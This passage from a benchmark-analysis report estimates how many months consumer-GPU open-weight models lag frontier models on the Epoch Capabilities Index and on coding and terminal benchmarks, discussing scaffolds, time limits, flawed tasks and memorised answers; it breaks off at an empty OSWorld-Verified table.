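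Using many thresholds doesn't help if the scores are not comparable. The analysts found that one independent evaluator had run every model in the same way on only 6 of the 17 benchmarks. METR's time horizons met this standard, but Terminal-Bench, the other clearly agentic test in the set, did not because its leaderboard accepts submissions with different scaffolds. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, every score that first put an open-weight model past a threshold came from the model's developer or another public source. Such scores tend to be too high, which would shorten the measured lag.

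Other errors lengthen the measured lag. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and if that helped its models, closed models would have crossed thresholds too early. Evaluators who want to keep their questions private often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. These errors mainly affect private tests, so the lag measured on those tests may be somewhat overstated.

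Counting only the first model to cross a threshold adds another bias, because that model tends to be one that had a lucky run. Suppose five frontier models each have an even chance on every one of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and each takes the test once. Their true level is 50 percent, but the highest of the five scores will average about 56 percent. The more models an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that one will have a lucky run early. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so the frontier seems to cross too early and the lag comes out too long. The imbalance is probably worse for consumer-GPU models. Epoch gives priority to models near the frontier in its benchmark database, so small models are underrepresented, and some of the missing ones may have crossed a threshold first. Running each model several times, as Datacurve does for DeepSWE, reduces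 the effect of luck but doesn't correct for missing models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark separates models well only while they score in its middle range. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which scores bunch near the top. A benchmark can therefore stop separating frontier models just as small models start to do well on it.

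The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, deals with this by combining many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

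where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. A computer adjusts the values for all models and benchmarks together until the expected scores fit the real ones as well as possible. Two models that have no test in common can still be placed on the same scale, as long as results from other models link their tests. The calculation uses no release dates, so nothing in it forces capability to rise over time.

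Under Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's ECI is its value of C, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to get an ECI. Epoch uses two equally difficult benchmarks to show the effect of slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model's ECI has to rise by about 35 points for its score to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only by about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

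Those slopes also determine how much a small error in a score changes the lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, a frontier score near 50 percent rises by a little over 2 percentage points a month on WeirdML and about 6 on ARC-AGI. If a different scaffold adds 5 points to a model's score, the lag changes by about two months on WeirdML and by less than one on ARC-AGI. Errors change the lag far more near the top of the scale. At 95 percent, the expected WeirdML score rises by less than half a point a month, so an error of 2 points changes the lag by more than four months.

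Ho and colleagues acknowledge that describing a model by one number is a simplification. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and Claude models did worse. A small model could likewise have a shorter lag on agentic tests than on the index if its developer tuned it for programming, or a longer one if its developer concentrated on exam questions. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. The index averages over these differences but cannot remove a difference that consistently favours the same developer.

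Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the software engineering index is closer to agentic work. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and refits only the models' capability.

### From index points to months

The index can be used like any other test score. In Epoch's data of September 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which fits on a gaming card at 4 bits, has an ECI of 145.03 and a release date of 14 April 2026. The first frontier model with a higher ECI is OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.06 and was released on 16 April 2025, so the lag is 11.9 months. The data contain no values for Qwen's dense 27-billion-parameter models, one of which may have reached that score earlier.

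This lag can also be split into an open-weight lag and a size lag. The first open-weight model of any size to score above 145.03 was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, which makes the open-weight lag 6.7 months and the size lag 5.2. The split is much less certain than the total, because a large Qwen model had come within 0.26 points of the threshold in July 2025. If that model counted as reaching it, the open-weight lag would be 3.3 months and the size lag 8.6.

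The uncertainty in the total is also large. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs from 142.09 to 148.05. The lag is 15.9 months at the bottom of that range, where the matching frontier model is o1, and 8.2 months at the top, where it is GPT-5. These figures don't include uncertainty in the frontier models' own values. The index therefore supports an estimate such as "about a year, give or take four months", but not one to the nearest month.

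Another way to calculate the lag is to divide the gap in points by the rate at which the frontier gains points. On the day Qwen3.6-35B-A3B came out, Epoch's fitted frontier line was almost 15 points above the model's score. At 14 points a year, that gap is about twelve and a half months, close to the result from o3. But the answer depends on using the right rate. Before reasoning models, the frontier gained only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap would be about two and a half years.

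To estimate the open-weight lag in 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points.

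The 5 percent rule is a generous definition of catching up. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six, and dividing 8 points by 14 points a year gives almost seven months. The 5 percent rule also favors models with few test results, because their wide range of possible values puts them ahead in more of the samples and makes them seem to catch up sooner. Small models often have few results, so the stricter rule is safer for them.

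Estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model from April 2026, range from 2.2 to 8.5 months depending on the method. yaroslavvb matches it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, for a lag of 2.2 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the lag at about 8 months, using 16 benchmarks, a capability scale similar in principle to Epoch's, and fitted trend lines. In Epoch's September data, GPT-5 is the first frontier model to score above DeepSeek V4 Pro, for a lag of 8.5 months. The choice of tests probably explains most of the difference between the yaroslavvb and Epoch figures, since both follow the same rule.

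A model's index value can also change over time, because Epoch AI fits all models together and new results for some can shift the values of others. GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 159.35 in the data for the May estimate and 161.71 in September. That difference of 2.4 points equals two months of progress at the frontier's current speed, so a lag calculation should use values from a single version of the index.

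### Which date to count from

All of these methods rely on release dates, which can be ambiguous. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement would lengthen the lag of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 11.9 to 15.8 months, although the version OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced. Epoch dates o1 to 5 December 2024 in its study of gaming cards and to 17 December in its ECI data, which changes any lag measured from o1 by 12 days.

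A release date is also a poor guide to when training ended. A company may test a finished model for months, and Epoch notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Developers of small models can hold them back too. Release dates suit someone deciding what to run at home, because nobody outside the company could use the model before then. Measuring how long an ability takes to spread after it first exists anywhere should start from when the frontier developer has a working model, and the lag between release dates will usually be shorter than that.

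## The record on repairing real code repositories

SWE-bench Verified has the longest record among the agentic tests. When OpenAI published it in August 2024, the best agents solved 20 percent of the original SWE-bench and 43 percent of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of its tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The table shows the first frontier model and the first small model to pass each score on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task. It leaves out models above 40 billion parameters, which need two RTX 5090s.

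| Score | First frontier model | First consumer-GPU model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.4), 20 June 2024 | OpenHands LM 32B (37.2), 31 March 2025 | 9.4 |
| 40 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (49.0), 22 Oct 2024 | SWE-agent-LM-32B (40.2), 30 April 2025 | 6.3 |
| 50 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (62.3), 24 Feb 2025 | Devstral Small 1.1 (53.6), 10 July 2025 | 4.5 |
| 60 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (62.3), 24 Feb 2025 | gpt-oss-20b (60.7), 5 Aug 2025 | 5.4 |
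| 70 | Claude Sonnet 4 (72.7), 22 May 2025 | Qwen3.5-27B (72.4), late Feb 2026 | about 9 |
| 75 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2), 29 Sept 2025 | Qwen3.6-27B (77.2), 22 April 2026 | 6.8 |
| 80 | Claude Opus 4.5 (80.9), 24 Nov 2025 | none by 5 Dec 2026 | at least 12.4 |

The six completed lags average about seven months. The developers reported the scores themselves, and each chose its own scaffold. Alibaba Cloud reports the 77.2 score for Qwen3.6-27B, and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-bench Verified (generic score)*, a page that collects published results, lists the scores for Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-20b.

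Some of the lags would be longer under a looser rule about scaffolds. OpenAI reported 33.2 percent for GPT-4o and 41.3 for o1-preview, which both came out before the Claude models in the first two rows. It ran them in Agentless, a scaffold that takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting it choose each command. Counting those runs would add a little over a month to each of the first two lags. The lag at 50 would grow much more. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0 in Anthropic's scaffold, but about a week after its release it scored 53 in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold that Mistral also used for Devstral's 53.6. When both models are run in OpenHands, the lag at 50 is 8.6 months, almost twice the figure in the table.

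### How small models became usable agents

In late 2024 small models could write a decent function but did very poorly as agents. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of the best small coding models of the time, solved about 7 percent of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands. It often repeated the same command until it ran out of steps. In December 2024 SWE-Gym, a paper that introduced a collection of practice tasks for coding agents, raised the model's score to 20.6 percent by training it on records of successful attempts. The score reached 32.0 percent when the model attempted each task 16 times and a second model picked the most promising attempt.

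If that 32.0 percent score counts, the lag at the 30 percent mark is 6.3 months. But then frontier developers' scores from repeated attempts would have to count too. Anthropic reported 70.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with repeated attempts, compared with 62.3 percent for a single attempt. In May 2025 it reported 80.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 with repeated attempts, six months before any of its models passed 80 percent in a single attempt.

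Small models then improved very quickly, with their best single-attempt score rising from 37.2 percent at the end of March 2025 to 60.7 percent in early August. The frontier rose from 62.3 percent in February to 74.9 percent in August. The first Devstral Small, which scored 46.8 percent in May, was an early sign that companies had begun to build small models specifically for agent work. Within two months, Devstral Small 1.1 scored almost seven points higher.

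The 60.7 percent score for gpt-oss-20b is the least reliable entry in the table. OpenAI reported 62.4 percent for the larger gpt-oss-120b, but SWE-bench's maintainers measured that model at 26 percent using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. GPT-5 scored only about ten points below its reported result in the same scaffold. If gpt-oss-20b is excluded, the first small model to pass 60 percent was KAT-Dev-32B, for which the Chinese company Kuaishou reported 62.4 percent in late September 2025, and the lag would be about seven months.

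Other small models also score much lower outside their developers' setups. Qwen reported 73.4 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but Red Hat AI got 54.8 percent when it tested the same model before compressing it. Part of the difference may come from shorter time limits or a scaffold that suits the model badly. Still, someone who runs one of these models in an ordinary scaffold shouldn't expect the announced score, and the lag they see is probably longer than the table suggests.

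The lag at 70 percent depends on whether the hardware rule allows one graphics card or two. Kuaishou reported 74.6 percent for KAT-Dev-72B-Exp in October 2025, four and a half months after Claude Sonnet 4. At 4 bits and with the cache for 100,000 tokens, a model of this size and design takes up about 60 of the 64 GB on two RTX 5090s. It just qualifies as a consumer-GPU model, though very few people own such a machine. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and also needs two of these cards, reached 70.6 percent in early February 2026. The first model to reach 70 percent on a single card was Qwen3.5-27B, released later that month.

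Qwen then gained almost five points in two months. Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2 in April, the same score Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the previous September. Alibaba Cloud compared it with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the company's largest open-weight model of the previous generation, which scored 76.2 with almost fifteen times as many parameters.

### The last points on SWE-bench Verified

After April, small models gained only two more points in seven months. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) lists scores of 77.8 for Qwen3.8-27B and 79.2 for Inkling 2 Mini, both taken from Thinking Machines Lab's launch table. Qwen no longer lists this test on its model card for Qwen3.8-27B, so the 77.8 comes from a competitor. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that its coding comparisons use different setups for different models.

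Measured at each small model's own score, the lag behind the frontier grew quickly over this period, from 6.8 months for Qwen3.6-27B to nearly nine for Qwen3.8-27B and almost twelve for Inkling 2 Mini. No small model has yet reached 80 percent, more than a year after a frontier model did. Taken literally, these figures mean that small models almost stopped catching up in the spring of 2026.

Inkling 2 Mini's 79.2 percent is equivalent to 396 of the 500 tasks, four short of the 80 percent threshold. At a success rate near 80 percent, the standard error of a score on 500 tasks is about 1.8 points, so a second run might well pass 80. Opus 4.5's 80.9 percent is also less than one standard error above Inkling 2 Mini's score.

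Models of very different sizes also score similarly here. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* lists 80.2 percent for Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, and 77.6 percent for the original Inkling, which has 975 billion. Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion, scores between the two.

Faulty tasks are one reason scores bunch together. In one of OpenAI's examples, the task is to make a tool that draws diagrams of Python code take type hints into account. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails on import. Overly strict tests like these account for about three fifths of the flawed tasks OpenAI's reviewers found.

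A model can pass such a test by luck or because its training data included the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, more than three times the gap between the scores of Inkling 2 Mini and Opus 4.5.

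OpenAI also tested directly for memorised answers. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to draw them out of another model, and checked the strongest cases by hand. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored the 80.9, named the file and function changed in one repair and quoted a code comment word for word. OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of how many points this knowledge added to Opus 4.5's score, but solving only five fewer tasks would have put the model below 80.

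Leaked answers probably make the lag look longer near the top of the scale. Thinking Machines Lab found that small models can store fewer facts, so they should memorize fewer exact repairs from thousands of software projects. However, OpenAI didn't test any model small enough to run on a gaming card, and a developer that trains a small model heavily on these 12 projects could get it to memorize the repairs too.

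Recent frontier scores are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported 87.6 percent for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and the Inkling-Small card lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 93.0. If about 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, a model that scores 93 percent must have passed at least 47 of the flawed ones. Small models have matched neither score, but a model's inability to guess the names of hidden functions matters little to a user who wants working repairs.

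*90.0% on SWE-bench Verified using Qwen3.6-27B-FP8*, a post, disputes that there is still a gap. The score is for an 8-bit version of the model, run on consumer cards. Alibaba Cloud lists the model at 77.2. Quantization can't have added 13 points, so nearly all of the gain must come from how the model was run, for example from more attempts or extra checking. If the result holds, someone willing to wait can get more than 80 percent from a gaming computer. It doesn't close the gap in the table, which allows one attempt per task. If both sides were allowed more effort, the comparison would start from Claude Sonnet 4's 80.2 in May 2025.

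The lag of 6.8 months at 75 percent is therefore better evidence than the still-open gap at 80 percent. The test lost most of its value for measuring frontier models when OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, two months before the first small model passed 75 percent.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has a newer and shorter record. At its launch in September 2025, the top models solved about 23 percent of the public tasks but scored above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. The small models in this table were tested on Qwen's corrected tasks, and the frontier models on the originals.

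| Score | First frontier model | First consumer-GPU model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | GPT-5.1 (50.8), 12 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.6-27B (53.5), 22 April 2026 | 5.3 |
| 55 | GPT-5.2 (55.6), 11 Dec 2025 | Qwen3.8-27B (61.7), 14 Aug 2026 | 8.1 |
| 60 | Claude Opus 4.7 (64.3), 16 April 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B (61.7), 14 Aug 2026 | 3.9 |

GPT-5.2 passed 53.4 almost two months before Opus 4.6 did. Qwen3.6-27B therefore trails the frontier by 4.4 months at its own score, rather than the two and a half months measured against Opus 4.6. Small models have yet to match frontier scores above 61.7. A frontier model had reached 80.3 by July 2026, when OpenAI published its audit of the test, and more than four months later no small model has a comparable score.

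Qwen's corrections could change these lags a lot. Qwen3.8-27B's 61.7 percent on the corrected test is equivalent to somewhere between about 43 and 61.7 percent on the original. The low end assumes that Qwen repaired all of the roughly 30 percent of tasks that OpenAI considers broken, and that its model would have failed every one in its original form. The second assumption is too harsh, because a model can't score 80.3 percent on the original test without passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Since the frontier had passed 50 percent by November 2025, the lag for Qwen3.8-27B could be anything from about four months to a little over nine.

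The gain from one Qwen model to the next is more reliable. Alibaba Cloud published a score of 53.5 for Qwen3.6-27B in April, and Qwen listed the same score in August after re-running its earlier models on the corrected tasks. The two small models therefore appear to have been scored the same way, and the 8.2-point gain is probably real.

The scaffold matters as much as the corrections. On Scale's public leaderboard, which uses one standard setup, the best score was about 59 percent in mid-2026, while developers reported 70 to 80 percent in their own scaffolds, according to systems-analysis.ru's *SWE-bench Pro*. Qwen's 61.7 was measured in Claude Code, so comparing it with the leaderboard would make a model for a gaming card appear to be ahead of the entire frontier. Scale AI also changed the tests slightly in February 2026 by removing some outdated ones.

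Thinking Machines Lab uses another version, SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, which has 51 tasks. Botmonster Tech lists Inkling 2 Mini at 77.9 percent on it and Qwen3.8-27B at 73.8, a difference of about two tasks. Despite the "Hard" label, Qwen3.8-27B scores 12 points higher on this version than on the public set, which might be due to repaired tasks or a different scaffold. Neither score belongs in the table above, and Inkling 2 Mini has no published result on the public set.

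### DeepSWE

DeepSWE clearly separates models that score within three points of one another on SWE-bench Verified. Cognition, an American company that makes coding agents, gives a DeepSWE score for Inkling-Small in *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026). The developers of the other three models published their own models' scores.

| Model | Parameters | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
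| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 77.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 77.8 | 42.2 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 79.2 | 48.2 |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 80.2 | 17.4 |

Between April and August, Qwen's small model gained 28.9 points on DeepSWE, which tests long programming tasks, but only 0.6 on the older SWE-bench Verified. Inkling-Small has ten times as many parameters as Inkling 2 Mini and scores slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified, but it solves far fewer DeepSWE tasks. Cognition raised Inkling-Small's DeepSWE score from 17.4 to 60.1 with further training, so the model's size did not cause its low score.

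Part of Qwen's gain could come from preparation for the test, since Datacurve published DeepSWE after Qwen3.6-27B came out but before Qwen3.8-27B did. Between those two models, the score also rose from 49.3 to 79.0 on Qwen's in-house programming test, but only from 36.2 to 42.3 on NL2Repo-Bench, in which a model writes a whole repository from a description. Opus 4.6 scores 47.6 on NL2Repo-Bench, so Qwen3.8-27B had not caught up with it on that task after six months.

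To calculate a lag on DeepSWE, we need the dates when a frontier model first passed 42.2 and 48.2. The benchmark is newer than many of the models on it, and some older models may never have been tested. When DeepSWE launched, GPT-5.5 led with 70 percent, sixteen points ahead of its nearest competitor, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Counting from GPT-5.5's release in late April 2026, the lag is at least 3.7 months for Qwen3.8-27B and 6.9 months for Inkling 2 Mini.

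An earlier frontier model may have reached these scores first. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 24 percent at launch, so the full model could plausibly have passed 42 or even 48 percent. That would make the lags 5.3 months for Qwen3.8-27B and 8.5 months for Inkling 2 Mini. Frontier models probably didn't reach these scores much before March. Opus 4.6, released in early February, solved only 28 percent at its highest effort setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released later that month, is at 30 percent in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, a copy of the leaderboard from June. If early February is the earliest likely date, the lag is about four to six months for Qwen3.8-27B and about seven to nine and a half months for Inkling 2 Mini.

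These estimates combine launch scores from version 1 of the test with small-model scores from version 1.1. The tasks are the same, and *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that overall pass rates and the order of the models stayed close to version 1 after Datacurve changed the grading and removed unreliable tests. Individual models' scores can still change a lot. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at the same effort setting, scored 28 percent on the launch leaderboard and 37 percent on the June copy. A nine-point shift would matter for a model just below 42 percent, but GPT-5.5 was far enough above both thresholds that there is no doubt it crossed them.

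DeepSWE also helps compare Qwen3.8-27B with Opus 4.6, a comparison that Qwen's corrections left unsettled on SWE-bench Pro. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2 on DeepSWE, 14 points above the 28 that Opus 4.6 scored at launch. Different scaffolds could explain several of those points, but probably not all 14. A model that fits on a gaming card had therefore most likely caught up with Opus 4.6 at this kind of work by August 2026, about six months after Opus 4.6 was released.

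It's less certain that Inkling 2 Mini improved on Qwen3.8-27B. Its six-point lead is about seven of the 113 tasks, and the leaderboard gives margins of up to four points either way for a single model. Artificial Analysis puts the two models level on its general index. Botmonster Tech also cites an independent test of real coding work that ranked Inkling 2 Mini below Qwen3.8-27B because Inkling 2 Mini read the code but didn't edit any files. Without Inkling 2 Mini's result, no small model has passed 45 percent, and the gap at that score has been open since April at the latest.

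No small model has reached 50 percent on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 scored 70 percent more than seven months ago, so small models trail the frontier by at least that long at every threshold from 50 to 70. The frontier has moved only a little since then. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) listed GPT-6 Astra at 74.1 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.4. In October, Meta reported 79.0 for Muse Wonder Full, the highest score on LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*.

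Most of what remains is size lag. Cognition's September table also lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 68.5 percent. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Cognition built its own SWE-2 from it. Moonshot published its paper on Kimi K3 in July, about three months after GPT-5.5 came out. Smaller open-weight models have also passed 60 percent. One of them, GLM 5.3 Flash, scored 63.4 percent with 320 billion parameters, which is still about four times as many as two RTX 5090s can hold. At Inkling 2 Mini's score of 48.2 percent, small models needed about four months more than Kimi K3 did.

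## The record on terminal and desktop tasks

If we accept the scores their developers publish, small models trail the frontier by roughly five to six months on command-line tasks, much as they do on code repair. The lag can be several months longer under the benchmark's own time limits. Small models have caught up faster on desktop tasks, where Qwen3.8-27B has overtaken Claude Opus 4.6, though it still trails that model on command-line tasks.

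### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out on 7 November 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Terminal Bench*, and version 2.1 followed six months later. The new version repairs 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine relied on outside software that had since changed, and eight gave agents too little time, memory or processing power to finish reliably even with a valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match the tests. One asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for the output of Spark SQL.

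Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists scores for 14 pairings of a model and a scaffold on both versions of the benchmark. Scores rose by 4.8 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 12.1. The order of the agents barely changed, as *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found across 19 agents. The changes vary too much to convert a single score from one version to the other.

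Alibaba Cloud reported a score of 59.3 for Qwen3.6-27B on version 2.0 in April, and Qwen listed it at 63.4 on version 2.1 in August. Developers scored the later small models on version 2.1. *Ornith-1* (Ornith Team, 2026) reports 64.2 for Ornith-1.0-35B, and *Inkling 2 Mini* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites 71.6 for Inkling 2 Mini from Thinking Machines Lab's launch table.

In the next table, the frontier scores for version 2.0 come from independent runs in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), and those for version 2.1 come from Snorkel AI. The small models' scores come from their developers.

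| Version | Score | First frontier model | First consumer-GPU model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 40 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (41.6), 29 Sept 2025 | Qwen3.5-27B (41.6), late Feb 2026 | about 5 |
| 2.0 | 50 | Gemini 3 Pro (55.1), 18 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (51.5), 16 April 2026 | 4.9 |
| 2.1 | 60 | Gemini 3 Pro (65.8), 18 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.6-27B (63.4), 22 April 2026 | 5.1 |
| 2.1 | 70 | GPT-5.3-Codex (79.1), 5 Feb 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B (73.0), 14 Aug 2026 | 6.3 |
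| 2.1 | 80 | GPT-5.5 (83.2), 23 April 2026 | none by 5 Dec 2026 | at least 7.4 |

The estimated lag at a score of 40 is probably too short. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 37.1 in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. OpenAI's models often score higher in the company's own Codex CLI. On version 2.0, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 73.3 in Codex CLI and 64.7 in Terminus 2. A similar gain would have taken GPT-5 past 40, making the lag about six and a half months.

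Uni-Agent's *Inference and Verification* gives Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a score of 42.5, which is nine points below Qwen's figure and short of the 50 threshold. Excluding that model would delay reaching 50 by only six days, until the release of Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3.6-27B passed 60 on version 2.1 of the benchmark but fell 0.7 points short on version 2.0, a gap of less than one task.

The date the frontier reached 70 is less certain. Snorkel AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 73.9 in Terminus 2, eight points above its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the same scaffold. Both models score 65.8 in Google's own scaffold, so the 73.9 is probably an error. If it is right, the lag at 70 is 8.9 months.

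No small model has beaten the 73.0 that Qwen3.8-27B scored in August. Inkling 2 Mini scored 71.6 in November, a difference of about one task. GPT-6 Astra had raised the frontier score to 87.4 by September, and evaluators have since moved to harder versions of the test.

Meanwhile, much smaller models have reached the lower scores. Ornith-1.0-9B, with a third as many parameters as Qwen3.5-27B, scored 43.1 on version 2.1. The 35-billion-parameter Ornith model also runs on home computers. In *Ornith-1.0*, Willison found that a 20 GB file of it handled long series of tool calls well.

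### How a time limit changes the lag

Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.3 on version 2.0, about the same as two much larger models. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) gives 59.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Qwen lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 59.3. The scores may not be directly comparable, because Qwen allowed its model three hours per task, 32 processor cores and 48 GB of memory, according to a copy of the model card, *Qwen3.6 27B*.

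In *TB2 evaluation progress*, the Hugging Face user zhiyuanhusf (2026) tested the same model in Terminus 2 under two sets of limits. With 24 cores, 48 GB of memory and twelve times the benchmark's time limit, the score came close to Qwen's, and several tasks ran for 8 to 14 hours or got stuck. Under the benchmark's own time, core and memory limits for each task, the score fell to about 45.5. Both scores rest on a single attempt at each task, so chance could account for several points of the difference. However, Vals AI independently measured a score close to the lower one, 44.9, in the standard setup.

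That drop lengthens the lag at 50 percent by four months. With Qwen's settings, small models passed 50 percent in April 2026, 4.9 months after Gemini 3 Pro. Under the benchmark's own limits, Qwen3.6-27B scores below 50 percent, and the first small model above it in Vals AI's results is Qwen3.8-27B in August, 8.9 months after Gemini 3 Pro. The August result is from version 2.1, which is slightly easier for most models, so the version change is unlikely to have lengthened the lag.

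If we instead compare Qwen3.6-27B with the first frontier model to reach its score, the lag is about five months with either of its two scores. At 44.9 it matches GPT-5.1, released 5.3 months earlier, and at 59.3 it matches Opus 4.5, released 4.9 months earlier. Frontier scores rose by more than 13 points in twelve days in November 2025, so even a large error in the small model's score barely changes the lag. The lag at a fixed threshold within that range is far more sensitive to such errors, because small models took months to cross the range.

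Longer limits can help large models too, so a fair comparison needs the same limits for every model. The table below compares published scores with results from standard runs. The standard-run scores come from Vals AI, including its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), except the Opus 4.6 score, which comes from Snorkel AI.

| Model | Version | Published score | Standard run in Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
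| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.0 | 59.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.0 | 59.3 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.1 | 73.0 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1 | 78.2 | 63.8 |

On version 2.0 the two Claude models score about the same either way, so the apparent ties with Qwen3.6-27B come from giving only one side extra time and hardware. (Opus 4.5 scored 58.4 without extended reasoning and 53.9 with it.) In the last two rows, by contrast, Qwen's August card puts both models more than 14 points above their standard runs. The card doesn't list the time limit, but the similar rise suggests both had generous conditions. Opus 4.6 leads by 5.2 points on Qwen's figures and by 5.4 in the standard runs, so its lead seems real.

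The benchmark's maintainers do not allow longer time limits on their leaderboard. In September 2025 Terminal-Bench (2025) removed what would have been the top score, from OpenBlock Labs, because the company had changed the timeouts, which the maintainers compared to giving one student more time in an exam.

Memory limits can matter as much as time limits. On a task that involves fitting a statistical network to data, Anthropic found that some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. If memory is tight, the machine runs out of it during installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models avoid the problem by writing the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library. Extra memory therefore raises only some models' scores.

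Some scaffolds use up the time allowed for a task faster than others. On version 2.1, Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.4 mini at 66.1 in Codex CLI and 36.9 in Terminus 2. Buchanan and colleagues found that switching from OpenAI's scaffold to Terminus 2 lowered its models' scores by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. They concluded that the models had lacked time rather than ability. Even a named scaffold doesn't guarantee equal conditions, since GPT-5.5 scored 83.2 in Codex on Snorkel AI's leaderboard and 57.3 in Vals AI's run.

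The score someone can expect from a gaming card depends on how long they can wait. If they leave a task running overnight, they can get something like Qwen's score, provided the computer has enough memory in addition to the card's. If they need the result within the benchmark's limits, they can expect a score closer to Vals AI's. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 33 minutes per task in Vals AI's test, longer than any other model on the list, and a home card may be even slower.

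A time limit may lower Inkling 2 Mini's score less than Qwen3.8-27B's. Artificial Analysis measured Inkling 2 Mini at 9.0 minutes per task and Qwen3.8-27B at 38.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, even though Inkling 2 Mini produced more tokens. Inkling 2 Mini could plausibly beat Qwen3.8-27B under the benchmark's limits, despite having a slightly lower published score.

### OSWorld-Verified

On desktop tasks, the small models' scores come from Qwen's August model card, and the frontier scores come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's model announcements.

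| Score | First frontier model | First consumer-GPU model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
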